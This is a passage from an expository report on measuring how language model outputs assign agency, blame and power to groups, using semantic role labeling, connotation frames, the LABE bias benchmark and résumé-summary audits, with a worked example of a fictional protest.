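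Atomic claims are about the right size for labelling, but they are paraphrases. A splitter may turn "three protesters, shot as they fled" into "Three protesters were shot" and "Three protesters fled". This is fine for fact-checking, but it adds a complete passive clause that the output did not contain. A framing auditor should label the original clauses, then record each clause's predicate and roles so that differently worded clauses can be compared.

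### The coding procedure

The steps below work for a human coder, a program or both together. The order matters because errors in early steps carry over into later ones.

1. Split the text into clauses, one for each verb with its own participants.
2. Resolve the pronouns, replacing "they" or "he" with the person or group meant.
3. Assign each actor to a level: a population ("protesters", "villagers"), an institution ("police", "the ministry"), an armed group ("the militia") or an individual ("a police captain").
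4. Find the predicate, the word that expresses the act or event. This is usually the verb, but in "made an arrest" it is "arrest", and in "the shooting continued" there is an act inside the subject.
5. Assign the roles according to what happened, not according to word order. A subject counts as an agent only if it could have acted on purpose.
6. Record the voice and form of the clause: active, passive with an agent, agentless passive, nominalization, intransitive or abstract subject.
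7. If the agent is missing, mark whether a reader can recover it from nearby text. The coding rules should fix the distance in advance, such as the same sentence or the one before, and should require that the text leave only one candidate.

An analysis that doesn't resolve pronouns misses many of the acts of whoever the text mentions most, because writers switch to pronouns for people they have already introduced. In the 2025 dissertation *Computational Framing Analysis*, Ali combined a grammar parser with software that matches pronouns to people to study how 1,334 news reports described the gunman and the victims of the 2022 school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. Right-leaning outlets presented the gunman as taking action significantly more often than left-leaning outlets did. Without the pronoun matching, a sentence that began with "he" would not have counted toward the gunman's total.

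The third step prevents coders from recording only a country's name, which can refer to its army, its government or its people. The name alone doesn't show which of them is presented as responsible. Abboud and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in their prompts by always writing "the armed forces of" a country, but a model's answer may be less specific. A text can also name a document instead of the people who produced it. Poudyal (2026), in *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?*, gives the example "policy requires disclosure", which has an active verb and a subject but doesn't mention the administrators who wrote or approved the policy.

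Coders should record the level for both the source and the output. If the source says "police" and the output says "an officer", the output still names an agent, but responsibility has moved from an institution to one employee. A change from "a gunman in the crowd" to "protesters" spreads the blame over everybody who came. A count of missing agents would not detect either change.

### PropBank, FrameNet and omitted roles

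Semantic role labeling automatically finds the participants of each predicate and the role each one plays. Most systems learn it from hand-labeled sentences, and the two main collections are PropBank and FrameNet. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2023) explain that linguists never agreed on one list of roles or on a formal definition of "agent". Most agents are alive, act on purpose and cause something, but some lack one or more of these properties.

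PropBank avoids the disagreement by defining roles separately for each sense of each verb and numbering them. Arg0 is generally the participant most like an agent, and Arg1 the one most like a patient. For "shoot", Arg0 is whoever fires and Arg1 is whoever the bullet hits. The numbers describe parts in the event, so they stay the same when the word order changes:

| Sentence | Arg0 | Arg1 |
|---|---|---|
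| Police shot three protesters. | Police | Three protesters |
| Three protesters were shot by police. | Police | Three protesters |
| Three protesters were shot. | None | Three protesters |
| Three protesters died. | None | Three protesters |

In the third row, the empty Arg0 shows that the clause leaves out whoever fired. The fourth row leaves out no Arg0, because "die" does not take one. Jurafsky and Martin make the same point about "fall", whose normal subject is the thing that falls. A program that searches for verbs with an unfilled Arg0 will therefore find "were shot" but miss "died". To catch "died", the auditor has to match the deaths to the killing in the source.

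FrameNet starts from situations instead of verbs. It calls each type of situation a frame (unrelated to framing in the sense of slant) and gives it named roles that many words share. For example, the verbs "rise" and "fall" and the noun "increase" all belong to a frame about changing position on a scale. A separate frame for causing such a change adds an agent. Similarly, the frame for killing has roles for a killer and a victim, while the frame for death has only the person who dies. A summary that replaces "killed" with "died" therefore uses a frame with no role for the killer.

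FrameNet also covers nouns, so it can treat "the killing of three protesters" like "killed three protesters". PropBank began with verbs, and a related project, NomBank, labels nouns, marking Apple as Arg0 in "Apple's agreement with IBM". An auditor should check whether a parser handles nouns, because many label only verbs and would miss "the shooting".

*Unrealized Arguments and the Grammar of Context* (Chaves, Kay and Michaelis, 2025) distinguishes two readings of a participant that a sentence leaves out. Either the context identifies the participant, or the sentence means only that someone or something filled the role. The agentless passive allows both readings. When "Forty people were arrested" follows "Police surrounded the square", readers can infer that the police made the arrests. "A man was shot last night", on its own, doesn't indicate who shot him.

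Petruck's *Meaning Representation of Null Instantiated Semantic Roles in FrameNet* points out that FrameNet, unlike other lexical resources, records omitted roles. One label marks omitted participants that the context identifies, another marks those that stay vague, and a third marks omissions that a grammatical construction permits. The missing agent of a passive gets the third label whether or not the previous sentence names it, so FrameNet's labels cannot replace the last step of the coding procedure.

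### Extracting who does what to whom

RELATIO, the software that Ash and colleagues wrote for their study of Congress, turns role labels into short statements that a researcher can count:

$$\text{agent} \xrightarrow{\ \text{verb}\ } \text{patient}$$

The program splits a text into sentences and runs a role labeler on each. It then merges different phrases for the same participant, so that "unemployment checks" and "unemployment benefits" become one entity. Named people, places and organizations keep their own entries, and a clustering algorithm groups the remaining phrases by meaning. The researchers left the verbs unmerged because the algorithm tended to group opposites such as "increase" and "decrease". The program attaches negation to the verb, so "did not lose" becomes "not-lose".

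This format records who acts on whom. "Terrorists threaten American troops" and "American troops threaten terrorists" contain the same words but produce different triples. Changing a sentence from active to passive doesn't change its triple. Lexicons that rate how much power or agency a verb gives its subject can also be applied to these triples.

The method reduced 17.3 million sentences to 1,638 recurring statements, partly by discarding any that occurred fewer than 50 times and partly by keeping only statements with an agent, a verb and a patient. That second filter suits a study of political stories, but it would ruin an audit of agent deletion, because it removes every clause whose agent is missing. An auditor who uses RELATIO should keep the incomplete statements and mark the gap:

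$$\varnothing \xrightarrow{\ \text{shoot}\ } \text{three protesters}$$

An auditor who counted every Arg0 as an actor would also overstate how active some groups are. Apart from procedural statements, the most frequent statement in the Congress data is "people lose job", with 606 occurrences. The software treats "people" as the agent because it fills Arg0 of "lose", but workers who lose their jobs have usually had something done to them, and the statement omits the employer. "Citizen abide law", with 420 occurrences, comes largely from the phrase "law-abiding citizens", which describes no particular action. A short list of exceptions for verbs such as "lose", "suffer" and "receive", whose subjects usually undergo the event, removes much of this error.

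### How accurate the labels are

Trained parsers score about 87 out of 100 on standard test data. *Revisiting Semantic Role Labeling* (Youm, Jones and Dorr, 2026) compares several on OntoNotes, a large collection of hand-labeled English text, using F1, which combines the share of predicted roles that are right with the share of true roles that the parser finds. AllenNLP, the tool that Ash and colleagues used, scored 86.7. Its developers put it into maintenance mode in December 2022, so it is increasingly difficult to run with current software. The replacement by Youm and colleagues scored between 86.2 and 87.5, depending on its language encoder, and the fastest version processed the full test set in 1.3 minutes, compared with 13 for AllenNLP.

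Language models do badly at this task without training or help, and well with both. When Youm and colleagues gave the open model gpt-oss-120b only instructions and definitions of the roles, it scored 42.2. Adding grammatical information about each sentence raised the score to 44.3. *LLMs Can Also Do Well!* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a much smaller model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. It scored 6.9 before training on the task and 85.6 afterward, or 88.1 when the researchers marked the verbs in advance. The prompts included PropBank's description of each verb's roles, and the model also checked and corrected its own answers. In tests on two other datasets, removing these aids lowered scores by 8 to 9 points.

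The low scores probably understate how useful untrained models are for an audit. The test counts a participant as correct only if the model marks exactly the right words. In one sentence, the full agent was "Fruit that shows a hint of black through the red color of the skin", and gpt-oss-120b marked only "Fruit". The test scores that as an error, although "Fruit" is enough for an auditor who wants to know who or what acted.

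gpt-oss-120b is also not a guide to the best current models. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports that frontier models reach about 95% on a related task, choosing which dictionary sense a word has, and that mistakes in the human labels now decide their ranking. Choosing from a list of senses is easier than finding participants in a sentence, so the figure does not apply to role labeling, but it makes it unlikely that a score in the forties is the best models can do.

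Accuracy also falls on unfamiliar kinds of text. Li and colleagues' trained model scored 89.1 on newspaper text similar to its training data and 81.1 on text from a different collection. Chatbot answers, with their bullet points and sentence fragments, could cause a similar drop. Ash and colleagues warn that parsers make more mistakes on complicated sentences, which can distort a comparison if one group uses them more. In an audit, a model might write long, qualified sentences about the police and short ones about protesters. The parser would then miss more of the police's acts, and the auditor could mistake the parser's errors for the model's framing.

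Running two parsers and reviewing only their disagreements is a poor safeguard against labelling errors. AllenNLP and its replacement gave different labels to 4.8% of words and the same wrong label to another 11%. A reviewer who looked only at the disagreements would have seen about a fifth of AllenNLP's errors. However, nearly half of the roles the parsers missed where they differed were modifiers such as time and manner, which matter little when counting agents.

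None of these scores covers the last step of the procedure, because the parsers work on one sentence at a time and recovering an agent often requires the previous sentence. The closest evidence comes from Chinese, where speakers often omit pronouns that are clear from context. *How Much Do LLMs Know About Chinese Zero Pronouns?* (2026) reports that a range of models performed consistently poorly, especially at noticing that something was missing. Larger models and those that reason before answering did somewhat better. A missing agent is easier to spot in an English passive because the verb form signals the gap. Even so, a person should check a model's judgments about which agents a reader can recover, particularly in languages where writers can drop the subject.

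### Eight clauses from the ministry shooting

Suppose a longer source about the fictional protest reports seven acts besides the march itself. Protesters threw stones and burned a police van. Police moved into the square, fired tear gas, arrested forty people, beat demonstrators with batons and shot three of them dead. A model retells this as follows:

"Protesters marched to the ministry on Friday. They threw stones at officers, and a police van was set on fire. Police moved into the square. Tear gas was fired, and forty people were arrested. The confrontation escalated into beatings, and three people died of gunshot wounds."

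The table applies the coding procedure, counting an agent as recoverable if it appears in the same sentence or the one before. Protesters are coded as a population and the police as an institution in both the source and the output.

| | Clause | Predicate | Agent in the clause | Patient | Form | Agent in the source | Recoverable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Protesters marched to the ministry | marched | Protesters | None | Active | Protesters | Already named |
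| 2 | They threw stones at officers | threw | They (protesters) | Stones, aimed at officers | Active | Protesters | Already named |
| 3 | a police van was set on fire | set on fire | None | Police van | Agentless passive | Protesters | Yes, from clause 2 |
| 4 | Police moved into the square | moved | Police | None | Active | Police | Already named |
| 5 | Tear gas was fired | fired | None | Tear gas | Agentless passive | Police | Yes, from clause 4 |
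| 6 | forty people were arrested | arrested | None | Forty people | Agentless passive | Police | Yes, from clause 4 |
| 7 | The confrontation escalated into beatings | beatings | None | None | Abstract subject and nominalization | Police | No |
| 8 | three people died of gunshot wounds | died | None | Three people | Intransitive | Police | No |

Clause 7 could mean that police beat protesters, that protesters beat police, or both. Clause 8 establishes that somebody fired, but the sentence before it names nobody, and a confrontation has two sides. The agent of an act counts as deleted if neither the clause nor the nearby text supplies it. Dividing by the number of acts the output reports for each actor gives the rates:

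| | Protesters | Police |
|---|---|---|
| Acts reported | 3 | 5 |
| Acts in the passive | 1 (33%) | 2 (40%) |
| Acts with no agent in the clause | 1 (33%) | 4 (80%) |
| Acts with the agent deleted | 0 (0%) | 2 (40%) |

An auditor who counted only passives would find almost no difference between the two sides. All three passives have agents that a reader can recover, and neither clause that hides the police is passive. The same mismatch appears on a larger scale in the stories that Park and colleagues studied, where passives became rarer as actors disappeared. Simple rules for finding passives also make errors. Poudyal searched for a form of "be" followed by a past participle, and describes the resulting counts as indicators, not perfect annotations. That pattern would miss the headline "Three protesters shot dead", which has no "were".

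Rules based on word order can reverse the roles. To link actors to verbs, Poudyal looked for an actor followed by a verb, with at most six words between them. The rule is reasonable for abstracts about education, but in "three protesters were shot dead" it would treat the protesters as the shooters.

Clause 7 is the hardest for software. It has an active verb and a subject, so a check for missing subjects won't flag it. A parser that labels only verbs will label the confrontation as the thing that "escalated" and miss the noun "beatings". The act is then left out of the data, and the police's deletion rate falls from two acts in five to one in four, although the output is no clearer about who did the beating. The sentence about a conversation that "escalated into an alleged sexual assault", from the dataset of Park and colleagues, has the same structure. To catch such cases, the auditor can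 search for nouns that express violence and ask who did it to whom in each case.

Keeping only complete statements, as a RELATIO-style filter does, would do even more damage. Only clause 2 has both an agent and a patient, so the filtered record of the day would show protesters throwing stones and no actions by anyone else.

The opposite mistake is to treat every clause without an agent as a deletion, which raises the police's rate from 40% to 80%. Readers of "Police moved into the square. Tear gas was fired" will understand that the police fired it, and repeating "police" in each clause would be poor style. Studies define deletion differently. Park and colleagues told their model judges to count an actor as removed when "the doer disappears from that action", but did not address cases where another sentence names the doer. A judge that followed these instructions literally would flag clauses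 3, 5 and 6.

An audit should still report both rates because, as Moreno-Medina and colleagues found, wording without an explicit agent can soften readers' judgment even when they know who acted. The auditor also must decide in advance which acts to count. Leaving out the march and the move into the square, which hurt nobody, raises the police's deletion rate from 40% to 50%, while the protesters' rate stays at zero.

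## Scoring agency and power across groups

The verbs in "police waited behind the barriers" and "police charged the crowd" give very different impressions of how much control the police had. A count of missing agents does not capture this difference, because both clauses name the police as the agent. To compare such impressions across groups, researchers score what each verb implies about its subject and object, then average the scores for each character or group.

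### Connotation frames

A connotation frame records what a verb implies about the people involved. *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films* (Sap et al., 2017) introduced frames for power and agency. Power is measured between the verb's subject and its object. In "He implored the tribunal to show mercy", the tribunal has more power than he does, but replacing "implored" with "demanded" gives him more power than the tribunal. Agency concerns only the subject, and is high if the verb implies that the subject is decisive and moves their own story forward. "Determine" gives its subject high agency, while "wait" and "experience" give low agency.

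Agency and power can differ. In "She amuses him", an example from *Contextual Affective Analysis* (2019), she has high agency but he has more power. Both also differ from sentiment. The same study found that news about the #MeToo movement portrayed women positively, but often without high power or agency.

Three crowd workers labeled each verb, covering about 1,700 verbs for power and 2,000 for agency. They saw placeholders such as "X rescued Y", so names and gender could not influence them. They still disagreed often. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.34 for power and 0.27 for agency. Two workers chose the same label only about half the time, although they rarely chose opposite labels (4% for power and 6% for agency). A single verb's label is therefore weak evidence, and the scores are useful only when averaged over many verbs.

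The labels also mostly favor the subject, with about 73% of the verbs giving it more power than the object and 78% giving it high agency. A group that is often the subject will therefore tend to score high almost regardless of what it does.

Sap and colleagues tested the frames on 772 film scripts, controlling for how much each character said. A rise of one standard deviation in high-agency verbs was associated with about 61% lower odds that the character was female. The same rise in low-agency verbs was associated with odds about a third higher.

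### From verbs to a character's score

Antoniak and colleagues (2023), in *Riveter*, automated the calculation in a program of the same name. Riveter matches pronouns to names, finds the subject and object of each verb, and looks the verb up in the lexicon. The subject and the object each get +1, 0 or −1, and a character's score is the average over all *n* of its scored appearances:

$$\text{score}(e) = \frac{1}{n_e}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e} s_i(e)$$

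*Moral Sparks in Social Media Narratives* (2023) gives two examples from the power lexicon. In "X pushes Y", X has the power, and in "X fears Y", Y does. A reader can use those labels to score this short invented report by hand: "The police pushed the protesters. The protesters feared the police and implored the minister to intervene. Later, the protesters trapped the police in a side street."

| Verb | Police | Protesters | Minister |
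|---|---|---|---|
| pushed | +1 | −1 | |
| feared | +1 | −1 | |
| implored | | −1 | +1 |
| trapped | −1 | +1 | |
| Average power | +0.33 | −0.50 | +1.00 |

The minister gets the highest possible score from a single verb, without doing anything, so an auditor should set a minimum number of appearances.

Agent deletion distorts these averages. If the report began "The protesters were pushed", the protesters would still score −0.50, provided the parser recognized the passive, but the police's score would fall from +0.33 to 0 because the push would no longer count towards their average. A low power score can therefore mean that a text presents a group as weak, or that it leaves out the group's use of force. Reporting the deletion rate beside the score helps readers distinguish these cases.

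### Scores that follow the facts

A difference in scores can also be accurate. In *Framing War Across Languages*, Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026) applied Riveter to 16,058 Wikipedia articles in 20 languages about battles fought since 1900. They translated the articles into English and compared how each language edition described its own side and the enemy. The Japanese, Hebrew and Russian editions gave their own side significantly more power and agency than the enemy, while the Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese editions gave it less.

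The gap in power between the two sides closely followed the share of battles that the language's side had won, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the 20 editions. The Japanese side won 61% of its battles and the Arabic-speaking side 31%. Winning armies capture and advance, so an even-handed account of a victory will contain more verbs that give the winner power. This pattern can look like national bias, with some countries boasting and others dwelling on their suffering, even when the accounts are even-handed.

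Some differences between languages remained after Xia and Gomez-Zara controlled for the outcome of each battle and for how editors worked on the article. Compared with English articles, the power gap was 0.34 higher in Japanese and 0.26 lower in Arabic. These remaining differences are better evidence of framing, but not conclusive, because a record of wins, losses and draws leaves out much of what happened, such as an army dominating a battle for weeks before losing it.

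A verb can also raise a group's scores for reasons unrelated to control. The Russian articles stood out for their use of "award", often in passages about medals. One soldier died leading a bayonet charge and "was posthumously awarded the Cross of St. George". Here "awarded" honors him but doesn't describe an action he took.

Fixed labels also ignore context. "Rescue" may imply something different when a firefighter rescues a boy than when a bank rescues a borrower. The annotators for *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (2020) therefore rated verbs in full newspaper sentences in English, Spanish and Russian. They covered 300 verbs per language in three contexts each, far fewer verbs than the original lexicon contains, because they had to label each new context separately.

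### Two meanings of agency

Researchers use "agency" both for a role in an event and for a personality trait. *Ways of Measuring Agency*, which analyzes newspaper stories about lynchings in Georgia between 1875 and 1930, treats agency in terms of actors and their actions. In psychology, agency is a trait that people have to varying degrees. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, define it as the capacity to set goals, plan how to reach them, and achieve them. Psychologists often contrast "agentic" qualities with "communal" ones, such as warmth and helpfulness.

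| Sentence | Agent of an act? | Trait language |
|---|---|---|
| She is ambitious and decisive. | No act | Agentic |
| She nursed her father for ten years. | Yes | Communal |
| Police shot three protesters. | Yes | Neither fits well |
| The police are devoted to the community. | No act | Communal |

The two meanings are related. *Verbs as linguistic markers* (Formanowicz, Roessel and colleagues, 2017) found that in Polish and German texts, groups that people stereotype as agentic, such as men and the young, were mentioned next to a verb more often than other groups. But the table shows how much the two meanings can differ in a single sentence. Connotation frames fall between them, since they need a verb with a subject but rate how decisive that subject seems. A trait classifier can find a difference between two groups even when a model names the agent of every act.

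### A benchmark for agentic and communal language

The largest trait-based test of language models is the Language Agency Bias Evaluation (LABE), from *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (Wan and Chang, 2024). It has 5,400 prompts, of which 2,400 are for biographies, 2,400 for reference letters and 600 for reviews of professors. Each prompt includes the person's race, gender and a name typical of their group, as in a request for a biography of Keisha, a 30-year-old Black female chef. The prompts cover four racial groups and two genders, with five names per group. Each name appears with every occupation and age, or with every academic department, so the requests are otherwise identical across groups.

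To build a classifier, Wan and Chang had ChatGPT rewrite sentences from Wikipedia biographies into agentic and communal versions, and two people checked the labels. The resulting dataset has 3,724 sentences. After training on it, BERT, a small language model, labeled 91.7% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 52.3% for a sentiment classifier and 46.7% for a word list.

The last figure probably reflects the word list's poor coverage. The test set had 174 communal sentences out of 373, or 46.7%, so the list scored exactly as if it had labeled every sentence communal. The published F1 scores are also consistent with this. The list probably matched few or no words in the test sentences, which were then labeled communal by default. The figure therefore does not measure how well the list works on sentences that contain its words.

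The 91.7% was also measured on sentences that ChatGPT wrote to be clearly agentic or communal. Ordinary text contains many sentences that are neither, and the classifier still labels each of them as one or the other. An auditor who doubts a score can check which words produced it. Aghababaei and colleagues do this for BERTAgent, another agency classifier, with a method called integrated gradients. It moves the input in small steps from a blank baseline to the real sentence, tracks how each word changes the output, and gives every word a share of the score. With a suitable baseline, the shares add up to the total. In a report on police, this could show whether a high agency score came from "decisive" or from "shot".

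#### How LABE turns labels into a bias score

LABE first subtracts the percentage of communal sentences, *C*, from the percentage of agentic ones, *A*. The bias score is the variance of these gaps across *k* groups:

$$g = A - C \qquad\qquad \text{bias} = \operatorname{Var}(g_1, \dots, g_k)$$

Because the two percentages add up to 100, a difference in *g* between groups is twice the difference in the share of agentic sentences. In ChatGPT's biographies, 42.5% of the sentences about men and 38.3% of those about women were agentic. The table below gives *g* for men minus *g* for women, so this 4.2-point difference appears there as 8.5.

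| Text | Comparison texts | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 10.1 | 8.5 | 10.9 | 8.5 |
| Professor reviews | 1.9 | 6.6 | 8.1 | 11.5 |
| Reference letters | 4.6 | 9.3 | 10.8 | 9.4 |

All three models used more agentic language for men in every kind of text. Wan and Chang also conclude that the models are more gender-biased than human writers, but only the professor reviews support this well. In biographies, two of the three models had a smaller gender gap than the human texts. A language model wrote the comparison letters from detailed biographical notes, because Wan and Chang found no public collection of human-written letters.

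Even the small human gap in professor reviews averages large gaps in opposite directions. Reviews favored men by 43.9 in accounting and women by 20.8 in fine arts. These figures are rough because those departments had only 20 and 35 reviews of women, respectively. The human texts also describe real people, whose careers differ. The models were given no such differences, so any consistent gap in their texts came from the race, gender and name in the prompt.

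#### Race and the intersection with gender

Differences by race were largest in Llama 3's professor reviews, where 32.7% of sentences about Black professors were agentic, compared with 42.6% for White professors. The share was 30.0% for Black women and 47.4% for Asian men, the highest of any group. In biographies, ChatGPT and Llama 3 used the most agentic language for Asian people.

Within each racial group, the models used less agentic language for women than for men, and women from a minority group always scored lowest. Wan and Chang emphasize Black women, who scored lowest in five of the nine combinations of model and text. Hispanic women scored lowest in the other four, including all three for Mistral.

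Wan and Chang found that the variance across all eight groups was usually higher than the variance by gender or race alone, and they report this as a higher level of intersectional bias. But the eight groups would vary more than the two genders or the four races even if being a woman and being Black each lowered the score by a fixed amount, with no extra penalty for being both. For ChatGPT's biographies, adding the separate effects of gender and race would give a variance of about 61, compared with the reported 66, so most of the variance can be explained without an effect specific to the combination. To look for such an effect, an auditor should test whether the gender gap differs between racial groups. In these biographies, the gap was smallest for Black people, at 3.4, because Black men and Black women both scored low.

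Chance alone would also keep the variance above zero, especially in the eight-group comparison, which has only 75 review prompts per group.

Wan and Chang also tried adding an instruction to "display no biases in language agency across gender or race". The average bias score fell from 56.8 to 34.0 for Llama 3, barely changed for ChatGPT (34.4 to 35.5), and rose from 45.8 to 57.1 for Mistral. In ChatGPT's reviews of White professors, the gender gap reversed, from 5.6 in favor of men to 16.8 in favor of women. Anyone relying on such an instruction should first test it on the model they use.

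### When the average hides the difference

LABE compares averages, so it can miss bias in a model that favors each group about equally often. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in summaries of job applications. They built 1,073 artificial résumés from the US government's standard descriptions of occupations and matched them with real job postings. Each résumé appeared under eight names, typical of men and women from four racial groups. GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 9B then wrote nearly a million summaries.

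Every summary had four sentences. The first three reported the applicant's experience, and the fourth explained how it suited the job. The models had to leave out names and gendered pronouns, so that a later reader would not learn the applicant's group. The applicant's name had almost no effect on length or sentiment. The researchers scored the fourth sentence with an agency classifier, which returns a value from 0 to 1.

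To separate the effect of the name from ordinary variation, they ran each prompt twice with the same name. For each model, the threshold τ is the difference that only 5% of these same-name pairs exceeded. The amplification ratio compares how often differences above that threshold occur when the name changes and when it does not:

$$R = \frac{P(|\Delta_{\text{different names}}| > \tau)}{P(|\Delta_{\text{same name}}| > \tau)}$$

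The table shows the pair of groups with the highest ratio for each model.

| Model | Groups compared | Average difference | τ | Pairs above τ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Asian men, White women | −0.001 | 0.169 | 9.6% | 1.93 |
| Llama | Asian men, White women | 0.000 | 0.227 | 8.8% | 1.76 |
| Qwen | Black men, Hispanic women | 0.001 | 0.282 | 7.5% | 1.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Asian men, Hispanic women | 0.000 | 0.327 | 5.3% | 1.06 |

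With Gemma, changing the name almost doubled the rate of large differences, but the average difference was a thousandth of a point because the large differences in each direction nearly cancelled out. The Asian man's summary scored much higher in 4.6% of the pairs, and the White woman's did in 5.0%. Name length did not affect the rate of large differences. Pairs of names from the same racial group usually had fewer large differences, which suggests that the models were responding to the racial group a name signals.

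GPT-4o-mini's ratio is low because its scores already varied widely when the name stayed the same, so changing the name added little variation. An applicant's score still differed more between names with GPT-4o-mini (0.08 on average) than with Gemma (0.05), so an audit should report the size of the differences as well as the ratio.

The two meanings of agency also conflict in one of the published examples. For the same applicant to a chief executive's job, Llama wrote of "the ability to direct staff, collaborate with the board" under an Asian woman's name and of "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability" under a Black man's name. The classifier scored the first phrase at 0.08 and the second at 0.90. Grammatically, the first should score higher, because the applicant is the understood agent of its verbs, while the second is a list of nouns. The wording did change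 with the name, but a recruiter probably would not notice a difference as large as the gap between the scores.

#### From summaries to hiring decisions

To see whether the wording could affect who gets hired, Nghiem and colleagues had two model judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma, score applicants' fit for the job from 1 to 10. The judges read the résumé, the whole summary, or only the summary's evaluative fourth sentence. If a version needs a score of at least 6 to pass, and *k* of an applicant's eight versions pass, the share of name pairs with opposite outcomes is *k*(8 − *k*)/28. For example, if two versions pass, that share is 12/28, or 43%. The table gives averages over 5,000 sets of eight versions, with summaries written by Gemma.

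| Judge | What it read | Scores differ by 2 or more | Name pairs with opposite outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Fourth sentence | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole summary | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Fourth sentence | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Whole summary | 8.3% | 4.4% |

When the judges read the résumés, some groups scored slightly but significantly higher than others, with Black and Hispanic women near the top and White men lowest. With only the fourth sentence, GPT-4o-mini's scores did not differ significantly between groups. This would have looked like an improvement in an audit of group averages, although individual applicants' results now depended more on their names.

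The practical effect was smaller when the judge read the whole summary, as a recruiter normally would. Large disagreements were then about as common as when it read the résumé. The risk was concentrated in the tenth of cases where the fourth sentence varied most in agency. In 15.2% of those cases, scores differed by 2 or more when the judge read the whole summary, compared with 7.2% when it read the résumé.

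The percentages of opposite outcomes also include ordinary randomness, because the researchers did not subtract the rate for repeated runs with the same name. Of the cases with a large difference between names, 72% to 88% also had a large difference between two runs with the same name. Changing the name mostly made unstable cases worse. A company could therefore find most of the risky cases without recording anyone's race or gender if it ran each application twice and sent those with very different summaries to a person.

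### Who leads and who needs help in generated stories

The prompt for a reference letter sets who the text is about, but stories generated by a model can also vary in who leads and who depends on whom. Lucy and Bamman (2021), in *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, had GPT-3 continue prompts that introduced a character. The stories described feminine characters as less powerful than masculine ones, even when the prompt used a high-power verb for the character. They also associated feminine characters more with family and appearance.

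In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and PaLM 2 prompts that did not specify the characters' identities, then examined which groups the models put in each role. Some prompts set up an unequal relationship, such as a star student helping a struggling one. Characters from minority groups appeared in subordinate roles far more often than in empowered ones, in some cases hundreds or thousands of times more often.

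Ratios that large should be reported with the underlying counts. If a model gives names typical of one group to 500 struggling students and one star student, the ratio is 500, and a second star student would halve it. The near-absence of star students with those names is a more stable finding than the exact ratio.

Role labels and verb scores could both miss this kind of casting. A struggling student who studies, asks questions and passes the exam is the agent of every clause and may get a high agency score, yet the story still presents the student as needing help. An auditor has to label the relationship between the characters over the whole story to detect this.

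Neither study covers models from 2025 or 2026. Park and colleagues collected retellings from 2026 models, but they measured whether actors disappeared, not which groups held power. An auditor who needs a figure for a current model would have to run the story prompts again and check the names in the new stories, because a wider range of names would change the ratios even if the plots stayed the same.

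## Measuring whether a population appears as a political actor

A summary of a war can mention a people in every sentence, with obvious sympathy, and never report anything they want, decide or do. Agustin Startari (2026) illustrates this in *The Syntax of Digital Dehumanization* with four invented sentences about overlapping events. The first, "Palestinians demanded an end to movement restrictions", reports a political demand. "Movement restrictions continued to affect Palestinians" still names a cause but reports no action by Palestinians. "Humanitarian conditions deteriorated in Palestinian areas" mentions only a need, and "The region remained a source of instability" presents their home as a danger to others.

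Only the first sentence clearly presents the Palestinians as political actors, although a sympathetic writer might well choose the third. A summary can also present people as political actors without approving of them, for example by reporting their demand and calling it unjustified.

### Social actors and dehumanization

*The representation of social actors*, a 1996 chapter by the linguist Theo van Leeuwen, catalogs the ways English texts can present people. Two of its categories, activation and passivation, correspond roughly to the roles of agent and patient. A text can also refer to people as a class ("non-European immigrants") or present them as a statistic.

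Van Leeuwen applied these categories to a 1990 feature about immigration in the *Sydney Morning Herald*. The article showed immigrants doing almost nothing except immigrating, and it usually expressed even that as a noun, such as "influx". It referred to immigrants as a class 48% of the time, compared with 17% for the government and 15% for Australians worried about immigration. One article can't show how newspapers in general treat immigrants, but the counts illustrate what to look for. Van Leeuwen also notes that analyzing a text cannot establish which of two portrayals is more accurate.

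Computational researchers came to the subject by studying dehumanization, which *Beyond the Explicit* (2025) describes as playing down a group's humanity and so weakening moral obligations towards it. *A framework for the computational linguistic analysis of dehumanization* (Mendelsohn, Tsvetkov and Jurafsky, 2020) measured four components: negative evaluation, denial of agency, moral disgust and comparison with vermin. It applied these measures to 93,977 paragraphs about LGBTQ people in the *New York Times* from 1986 to 2015.

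The descriptions became more positive over the thirty years, and associations with disgust and vermin weakened. The two measures of agency moved in opposite directions. The share of verbs that gave the group high agency, measured with connotation frames, fell by about 4 percentage points. The second measure, the average "dominance" (a rating of how powerful a word sounds) of the 500 words that the newspaper used most similarly to the group's labels, rose.

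The fall in high-agency verbs is weak evidence that the newspaper's coverage grew more sympathetic while portraying people as less active. The share of these verbs also fell for "American", so the newspaper's style may have changed in general. A low-agency verb can also be accurate, as in a report that gay men and lesbians in Nigeria "face harassment".

The finding that dominance rose is no more secure. Mendelsohn and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge paragraphs at the two extremes of each word-similarity measure. The workers' judgments supported the measures of evaluation, disgust and vermin, but not the measure of agency (p = 0.19). None of the methods can separate a journalist's views from those of the people they quote.

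*Beyond Hate Speech* (Saffari, Shafiei et al., 2025) tested whether language models could recognize dehumanization directly. The test set contained 906 dehumanizing social media posts and 906 that were not dehumanizing, about half of which were hateful in some other way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with an F1 of 85.8 when only the label "blatant" counted as a detection. Its F1 fell to 74.5 when "subtle" also counted. The published scores imply that including "subtle" raised the share of dehumanizing posts it caught from 93% to about 99%, but also raised the share of other posts it flagged from 24% to 66%.

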